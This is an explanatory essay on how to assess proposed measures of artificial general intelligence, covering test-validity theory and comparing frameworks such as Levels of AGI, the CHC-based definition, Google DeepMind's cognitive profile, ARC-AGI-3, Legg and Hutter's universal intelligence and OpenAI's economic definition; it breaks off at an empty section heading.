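# How to judge proposed measures of AGI when no agreed example of AGI exists

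## What an AGI framework is and what it means for one to be valid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, in contrast to software for a single job such as chess or translation. No definition is accepted by everyone in the field, but several companies, foundations and research groups have published AGI frameworks. A framework combines a definition of AGI with tests, a scoring rule, a threshold and a claim about what the score implies. Whether to trust a framework depends largely on validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a score measures what its name suggests.

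Whether a high benchmark score is evidence of AGI depends on how AGI is defined. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the newly released model's results on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score) of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. With the higher-scoring harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Games with fixed rules and closed goals cover only a small part of that, and the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

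The consultancy Forrester drew the opposite conclusion from the same result, declaring in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that AGI is here. It applied its analysts' August 2025 definition of AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Astra had learned within a session and, in a separate setup that let it run code, had written its own software libraries for the games. It had also collaborated, though weakly.

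Neither organisation disputes the other's numbers. Forrester deserves some credit for writing its criteria down a year in advance. Oddly, though, its definition refers to acting across domains, while the lowest of its four stages, which Astra reached, requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. Someone could therefore accept the definition but reject that stage as the threshold for AGI.

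### How the term came to have several meanings

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by the physicist Gubrud. He warned that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence had implications far beyond the military revolution that Pentagon planners then had in mind. By the phrase he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), repeats this wording in its historical sketch.

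Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. A group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with general abilities, and "artificial intelligence" had by then come to include chess programs and spam filters. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), they had already tried "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" when Legg suggested the term on a mailing list. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used it first.

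The book, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. It described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that solve varied problems and learn to solve ones they didn't know about when they were created. The two founding definitions therefore use different criteria. Gubrud's depends on whether a machine can stand in for people, while Goertzel and Pennachin's depends on whether it can learn and doesn't mention human level.

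Later uses widened the gap. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the meaning narrowed from any task a human can do, including making coffee, to tasks at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable ones. (It dates the term to the mid-20th century, which does not fit the record of Gubrud and Legg.) OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*.

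Others have moved toward superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objects to this shift in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the AGI community, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first, which would mean AGI has not arrived yet.

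People also use "AGI" as a slogan. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so outsiders can't check their claims.

### The five parts of a framework

A framework, unlike an announcement, has five parts that others can inspect, and any one of them can be wrong while the rest are sound. The proposal by Burnell and colleagues is a useful example because all five are easy to find in it.

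1. The definition fixes what would count as AGI. Here it is a system with the cognitive capabilities that humans have, sorted into ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Perfect tests of all ten would still miss the target for someone who, like OpenAI in its charter, thinks AGI is about economically valuable work. The authors themselves think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines.
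2. The tests are sets of tasks for each faculty, preferably ones kept private. If the tasks for attention in fact reward reading skill, or if their answers have leaked into a model's training data, the result is worthless however good the definition.
3. The scoring rule turns answers into numbers, in this case the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. Several tasks feed into each faculty, and a plain average could hide a memory task that the system fails every time behind others that it never fails.
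4. The threshold is the line between passing and not passing. The authors describe several profiles and draw no single line, so suppose that someone adopts one of them: above the median adult on all ten faculties. Move the line to the 99th percentile and the same system, with the same scores, may no longer qualify. Nothing in the data picks one line over the other.
5. The claim is what a passing score implies about the world. A system above the median on everything is, in the authors' words, "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts". That could be false with everything else in order, since response speed and a system's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) lie outside the ten faculties. The authors say plainly that such tests do not replace trials of a system in the setting where someone means to use it.

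ARC Prize and Forrester use the same test and scores, but they disagree about how to define AGI and how much of the definition a system must satisfy.

### What a test score can stand for

Psychologists have terms for describing these failures, which a school-leaving exam in mathematics can illustrate. The examiner sees marks, which are supposed to reflect mathematical ability. Mathematical ability and general intelligence are both constructs, meaning attributes that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from test results.

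Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same score. A pupil who sits two versions of the exam in one week should get nearly the same mark on both. AI systems' scores are often unreliable because their outputs involve chance. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeating a single task can produce wildly different results.

A criterion is an outcome, measured independently of a test, against which the test's scores can be checked. For a mathematics exam, the criterion could be the pupils' results in a university engineering course two years later. If the exam marks predict those results, the exam has predictive validity. Its construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting the marks as a measure of mathematical ability.

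A test can have one of these properties without the others. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, note that a studious scholar and an answer key both get 100% on an exam, although a piece of paper has no intelligence. The answer key is also perfectly reliable, because it will score 100% every time. It would fail next year's questions, which is why predictions about unseen tests matter. But a test can predict well and still not measure the intended ability. Suppose a mathematics exam has long, wordy questions and the university course has long, wordy textbooks. Marks could then predict course results quite well because both depend on reading. That might be good enough for an admissions office, but the marks would mislead anyone who wanted to know about mathematical ability.

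A test can also underestimate ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* mentions test takers who appear stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar to them.

### Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, Borsboom

The standard account of construct validity comes from a 1955 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In a passage quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), they wrote that construct validation is involved when people interpret a test as "a measure of some attribute or quality which is not 'operationally defined'". Anxiety is one such attribute, because no single outcome settles who is anxious in the way that a procedure with a ruler settles, and so operationally defines, an object's length.

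Their remedy was to use a theory that links the construct to other constructs and to things one can observe, and to check whether scores behave as the theory predicts. If a prediction turns out wrong, the researcher can't tell from that alone whether the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is mistaken, or the experiment was poor. Anyone who tests for AGI is in roughly this position, with the added difficulties that no agreed case of AGI exists to serve as a criterion and that the theory is underdeveloped.

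Later writers disagreed about what validity is a property of. Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that it belongs to the inferences and actions people base on scores, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Denny Borsboom and his co-authors replied in 2004 that validity belongs to the test itself. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.

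If "general intelligence" in machines is only a label for a bundle of separate skills, then on Borsboom's view no test of it can be valid, however consistent the scores are. On Messick's view, one could still ask whether a framework's scores support a particular use. They might be good enough to rank this year's models but not nearly good enough to settle a contract dispute over whether AGI has arrived. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the two views as complementary, with Borsboom's about what validity is and Messick's about how to establish it. That seems right, but Messick's is easier to use when deciding whether to trust a framework, because anyone can ask what conclusion the scores are supposed to support and what evidence backs each step, while nobody can yet look inside a model and identify its general intelligence.

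Freiesleben and Zezulka write the structure of such an argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with additional assumptions A, imply the inference I. Making the argument involves stating the assumptions, collecting evidence for and against them, and limiting the inference to what that evidence supports.

The most limited useful inference from a test is about how a model will perform on new items of the same kind. The average error on n test items, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ, estimates the expected error on new items. This estimate is reliable if the model has had no contact with the test items, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Even if ARC-AGI-3 meets all these conditions, the result applies only to more games from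 the same distribution. Extending it to other kinds of unfamiliar problem requires more assumptions, and extending it to general intelligence requires still more. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a similar point in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, saying that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out many other aspects of AGI.

### How often benchmark authors supply the evidence

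*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest check on current practice, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. The review started from 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its authors claimed.

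Just over half of the articles (53.4%, or about 238) presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and only 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader who sees only two scores can't tell whether the difference between them could easily be due to chance. For example, a model that gets 62 of 100 independent questions right has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a rival's score of 58 is only weak evidence that the rival is worse.

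Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. About a third (32.4%) compared the models with a human baseline, which is people's measured performance on the same tasks. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The 53.4% probably overstates good practice, because Bean and colleagues accepted as evidence even a suggestion by authors that their design captured users' intentions better. Agreement between two reviewers coding the same article was also moderate at best, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and many AGI frameworks are released that way, so the percentages do not carry over directly to them.

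Branford and Kraft conclude from the review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This conclusion is stronger than the data support. A benchmark published without such evidence may still measure what its developers hoped, but readers have no grounds for believing that it does.

The review reaches a more measured verdict in its own worked example, GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, even though models do noticeably worse on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. They are more doubtful about treating the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two. Inferring general intelligence from any set of benchmarks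 is a much larger step than inferring logical reasoning from school arithmetic.

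## What the main frameworks measure

Five of the six main AGI frameworks compare AI systems with people, but the people differ by framework: adults skilled at a task, a well-educated adult, a cross-section of the public, first-time players of a game, or humans doing paid work. The sixth is a formula from theoretical computer science that doesn't involve a comparison with people. The frameworks also use different units, so nobody can convert a score on one into a score on another.

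### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate AI systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard, and it has only two values: narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) and general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). Performance has six levels:

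- Level 0, No AI: ordinary software, such as a calculator.
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, Competent: at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at or above the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in the original version): at or above the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English, and for programming it presumably means programmers. Level 2 is harder to reach than it sounds, because the median programmer is much better at programming than the median adult.

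A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. The current version of the paper, from September 2025, still lists Competent AGI as not yet achieved. That listing is of little use for judging the systems of 2026, because the example ratings are for models from 2023 and Morris and colleagues call them approximate.

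"Levels of AGI" considers Competent AGI the best match for most older definitions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. People who accept the whole scheme can therefore still disagree about which level should count as AGI.

Six principles lie behind the scheme, which Morris and colleagues drew from a review of nine earlier formulations:

1. A definition of AGI should be about what a system can do and not how it does it, so consciousness and human-like thinking are not requirements.
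2. It should cover both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones (those that depend on monitoring one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help), but not physical ones.
4. Potential is enough. A system that could replace workers qualifies even if the law keeps it out of the workplace.
5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even when those are awkward to score automatically.
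6. The definition should describe stages along a path, as the levels of driving automation do for cars, and not a single endpoint.

The paper proposes no benchmark, so anyone applying the scheme has to supply the tests. They would choose a broad set of tasks, measure skilled adults on each, and find the system's percentile among them. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the set, whether any are compulsory, and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people aren't good at everything either.

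A system's rating depends heavily on what share of tasks counts as "most", which is left unspecified. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on six of ten tasks, the 60th on three, and the 20th on one. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if "most" means nine in ten, and an Emerging AGI if the system must meet the threshold on every task.

The framework is easier to use for showing that a system is not AGI than for showing that it is. A tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. To show that a system is AGI, testers have to keep adding new tasks to a benchmark until the remaining failures are so odd that they make no practical difference.

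According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to treating generality as binary and propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. Their objection seems fair. Morris and colleagues want to describe progress in stages, but their generality scale has only two values, so a system that could do all office work except anything spatial would have to be put in one category or the other.

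A system's level also does not determine how useful or independent it is in practice. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was an Expert narrow system, but that it may have performed only at the Competent level for most users because good prompts were hard to write. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. Under their scheme an AGI could be a tool, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

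### Ten domains worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It specifies tests and scores each system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

The ten domains, each worth 10 points, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests together when people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as mental rotation at the bottom. Because these categories were derived from people, they may not fit machines.

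| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
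| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's ten points are split among narrower abilities, many of which have pass marks. Science, for example, is worth 2 points. A model gets both if it is proficient in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology, which it can show with top marks on the relevant Advanced Placement exams (which American school pupils take for college credit). Arithmetic is also worth 2 points, and a score above 95% on GSM8K earns both. To get any credit for common sense, a model has to score above 85% on a dataset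 about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about everyday morality. The test for storing long-term memories is less formal. The tester might ask the system to recall an address mentioned earlier in the day or summarise a draft it read yesterday.

The paper is not quite consistent about what these pass marks mean. Its discussion says that doing well on a dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient for having the ability, but its detailed instructions often call a given mark sufficient, subject to checks for memorised answers and for robustness (for instance, rephrasing the questions). A strict grader and a lenient one could therefore both claim to be following the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different totals, and they invite readers to judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable.

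The first version of the paper, from October 2025, gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and the current one gives 57%, so anyone quoting the result should check the version. As of August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its total does not measure the current frontier.

The domain scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 8 of the 30 for the three memory domains. The total would have been different if psychologists had treated memory as a single domain. "A Definition of AGI" concedes that equal weights are one choice among many, and that a sum can hide a crippling weakness. For example, a system with 90% overall and 0% for storing new memories would in effect have amnesia. The paper recommends reporting all ten scores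 along with the total.

They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. A model that can't retain anything from one day to the next can reread a very long transcript each time, and a model with unreliable recall can look things up. For some tasks, the framework therefore specifies whether search is allowed. It is allowed for current affairs but not for common sense.

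Other limits are that the examples are in English and partly specific to the United States, that the framework leaves out physical skills, and that the score does not directly predict automation. Another problem is that most well-educated adults would presumably fall short of the threshold named after them. Full marks require, among other things, competition-level algebra and geometry, undergraduate probability, and Advanced Placement exam scores that are often at about the 80th percentile of test-takers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested.

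### Ten faculties and a sample of the public

The Google DeepMind framework of March 2026 compares AI systems with a sample of real adults instead of an imagined one. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance and do not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

The framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The protocol for measuring these faculties has three stages.

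1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, stay private, vary in format, and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The authors propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school.
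3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, with a statement of the uncertainty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that item-response theory may work better than simple aggregation for combining results from several tasks into one score per faculty. Item-response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability from which questions they got right and how hard each question is.

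A percentile means something different here than in Levels of AGI, even though Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both. A system at the 60th percentile of a representative sample for legal knowledge, for example, knows more law than most of the public, who know very little. The same system could rank near the bottom among lawyers. A system could therefore be above the median on all ten faculties without coming close to Competent AGI.

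The paper also discusses reaching the 99th percentile on everything. It recommends this threshold over beating the best person in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. It still calls for further scrutiny of any system that reaches the threshold, since no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability.

They also want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, for example, the test no longer measures memory. They argue that the people in the comparison sample should then at least have the same tools.

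All the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. The authors don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce real ones, and they see large gaps in the tests for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition. To help fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April 2026 and results were due on 1 June, but the announcement page had none as of November.

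*Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation, describes one of the four grand-prize entries as a test of whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. The researchers ran it on eight models from four families. The test covers part of one faculty, metacognition, and a profile would still need scores from a human sample on the same tasks.

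Google DeepMind has also released a benchmark for reliability, which isn't one of the ten faculties. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a set of 544 simple, everyday prompts that tests whether models answer correctly every time, not just once. A good result on it therefore doesn't provide a cognitive profile.

### Efficiency of learning

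In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued that a measure of intelligence should assess how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. He rejected the assumption that skill itself reveals intelligence because, he argued, developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in the solution or supplying enough training data. For example, a chess program may beat every human but be unable to learn draughts.

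His formula for this, in slightly simplified notation, is:

I = Avg_T [ w_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · G / (P + E) ]

Here T is a task within some stated scope, θ_T is the level of skill that the system has to reach on it, and w_T is a weight that reflects how much the task matters. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training for the task, and p_C is its probability. The average runs over all tasks in the scope. The important part is the fraction, which has three terms:

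- G, generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training examples do not already give away. It is 0 if the best solution to the examples also solves the test, and it approaches 1 if the examples barely help.
- P, priors, is the share of the solution that was in the system before training began.
- E, experience, is the amount of relevant new information that the system received during training.

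Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with G = 0.5. System A started with few relevant priors (P = 0.1) and needed moderate experience (E = 0.4), so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. System B needed the same experience, but its designers had built in much more of the solution (P = 0.6), so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would give both systems the same score, but A would score twice as high as B on Chollet's measure.

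Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real AI system. Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that produces a solution, and no general procedure can find that length. It is also very hard to tell what information about a task a model already had from training on much of the internet.

The ARC benchmarks deal with this by controlling the terms instead of measuring them. Chollet designed the original puzzles to require only basic knowledge that nearly all people share, such as the ideas of objects and counting. Each puzzle gave only a few examples, and the test puzzles were new. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games in which GPT-6 Astra did well, takes a similar approach. According to ARC Prize (2026), the games reward exploring efficiently, learning on the fly and working out one's own goals, and a hidden set of games is meant to rule out memorisation.

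The score depends on how many actions a system needs. Under the rule that ARC Prize published at launch in March 2026, each completed level was scored by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system took, then squaring the result, with a cap at full marks. The baseline came from people playing the game for the first time. If it was 20 actions, a system that took 40 got (20/40)² = 25% for the level, and one that took 200 got 1%. Squaring makes the test much harsher on trial and error than a plain count of completed levels, which partly explains the low early scores. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reports scores below 1% for all the leading models, against 100% for humans.

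The score counts only actions in the game, not the computing a system does between them. It therefore reflects one part of Chollet's fraction, the experience a system gathers while playing, but not its priors. A model could use very few actions because it learns quickly, or because its training included thousands of similar games. Using hidden games makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because a hidden game can still resemble games in the training data. Human players have priors too, and some had presumably spent years playing video games.

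The only threshold for AGI comes from ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as humans do. Neither the formula nor the benchmark sets one.

### Reward across all computable environments

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they described intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned that into a formula:

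Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment μ is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as noughts and crosses. The definition represents goals only through these rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.

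K(μ) measures the complexity of environment μ as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The environment's weight in the sum is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. Without some such weighting, the infinite sum might not have a finite value.

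Suppose only two environments exist. In the copying environment, an agent earns reward by repeating the last symbol it saw. In the maze environment, it earns reward by finding an exit. The shortest program for the copying environment is 2 bits long and the shortest for the maze is 3 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the copying environment and 0.2 in the maze. Agent B has 0.4 in the copying environment and 1.0 in the maze.

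- Υ(A) = (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.25
- Υ(B) = (1/4 × 0.4) + (1/8 × 1.0) = 0.225

Agent A is therefore the more intelligent of the two.

But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure K on a reference machine, which can be any universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run every possible program). On a second reference machine with a built-in command for drawing mazes but none for copying, the maze program might take 2 bits and the copying program 3, which would swap their weights.

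- Υ(A) = (1/8 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.2) = 0.1625
- Υ(B) = (1/8 × 0.4) + (1/4 × 1.0) = 0.30

Now agent B is the more intelligent, although neither agent has changed and both get the same rewards as before.

A standard theorem bounds the difference between program lengths on any two universal machines by a constant, because either machine can run a translator for the other. The constant matters here because a difference of c bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c, though in many parts of computer science it is harmless. One bit was enough to reverse the ranking in the example, and a translator between two real machines could take thousands of bits.

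Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how much the score can depend on the reference machine. They proved that any computable agent, even a foolish one, can score as close as one likes to the highest possible score on some reference machine. On that machine, a very short program describes an environment that treats an agent normally while it behaves like the favoured agent, but never rewards it again once it deviates. This environment gets almost all the weight, so an agent that does something more sensible gets a low score. They used a similar argument to show that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that is optimal by construction on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

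Requiring a simple, natural machine does not by itself rule out perverse ones like these, because simplicity has to be measured relative to something. A machine with a strange built-in environment needs a long description in ordinary terms, but not when the description is written for the strange machine itself. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller looked for a neutral standard by asking which machines are easy for other machines to imitate, and proved that this method does not single out any machine.

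A more modest reply seems easier to defend: evaluators name the reference machine before testing any agent, then check whether the ranking holds on several other machines that nobody designed to favour a particular agent. Legg and Joel Veness did the first half of this in 2011, using a small existing programming language as the reference machine and testing simple learning agents on a random sample of short programs. This procedure gives a usable comparison, but only relative to the stated reference machine. Leike and Hutter's result rules out the stronger claim that the formula measures intelligence independently of that choice.

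No procedure can compute K in general, so any practical test based on the formula has to approximate it. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI. Nobody knows what value of Υ a human would have, and people might do rather badly on short, random programs that look nothing like the world they live in.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter has the opposite problem, because it gives a threshold without a measure. It refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't say how to count work. Suppose that AI does all desk work better than people and no manual work, and that desk workers put in 45% of all working hours but earn 60% of all wages. AGI has then arrived if work is counted by wages, but not if it is counted by hours. The charter also doesn't specify which humans AI must outperform, and outperforming the average accountant is much easier than outperforming the best one.

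It is uncertain whether manual work should count. A plumber's work is valuable, but Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. They see the reference to economic value in OpenAI's charter as a strength because it could serve as a yardstick. But they object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price, and that economic value seems to require deployment. A system could be able to do a job without ever creating value, for instance because the law reserves that job for humans.

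Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time, and that people probably won't agree even on the year it arrives.

Other economic definitions are more precise but have less to do with general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. This test has a clear pass mark, but the result would depend heavily on luck and market conditions. Morris and colleagues also worry about the risks of an AI whose only target is profit.

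GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, is an attempt to measure valuable work directly. It covers 44 occupations from nine sectors of the US economy in which most of the work is digital, favouring those with the largest total wages. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For each task, other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the model's is better, as good or worse. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

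Even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that a model meets the charter's definition. Each task comes with its instructions and files, and the model delivers its work in one go, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client wants and revising drafts. GDPval therefore barely tests whether a model is "highly autonomous", and it does not test any occupations outside its 44. It also sets no threshold for AGI.

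GDPval-AA, a variant of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis, compares models only with each other. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from deeplearning.ai, explains that two models get the same task and a third, Gemini 3 Pro, picks the better result. The outcomes are used to calculate Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. In the article, GPT-5.2 leads with 1428 and GLM-4.7 has 1185. On the usual chess scale, that gap means GPT-5.2 should win about 80% of their matchups. Because no human takes part, the ratings don't show whether a model outperforms people.

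### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Unit | Threshold for AGI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Percentile on each task, converted to a level from 0 to 5 | Several levels; Competent AGI, at the 50th percentile on most tasks, fits most older definitions | Adults who have the skill in question |
| A Definition of AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Points out of 100 across ten domains | 100 | A well-educated adult, represented by pass marks |
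| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Percentile on each of ten faculties | None fixed | Representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Generalization difficulty relative to priors and experience; in ARC-AGI-3, actions relative to a human baseline | None in the formula or benchmark; ARC Prize's definition requires human efficiency at learning any human skill | In ARC-AGI-3, people playing each game for the first time |
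| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward, weighted by the simplicity of each environment | None | None; the formula ranks agents relative to a reference machine |
| Economic definition (OpenAI's charter) | Unspecified; in GDPval, percentage of comparisons won or tied | "Most" economically valuable work; none in GDPval | Unspecified humans; in GDPval, experienced professionals |

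## Why the frameworks disagree and AGI cannot yet settle the matter

Legg and Hutter published their formula in 2007, and OpenAI published its charter in 2018. Neither has replaced the other. One explanation is that the field is young and its measures will converge in time. Another is that the frameworks measure different things. In that case, research could improve all of them without making them agree.

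### Will the frameworks converge?

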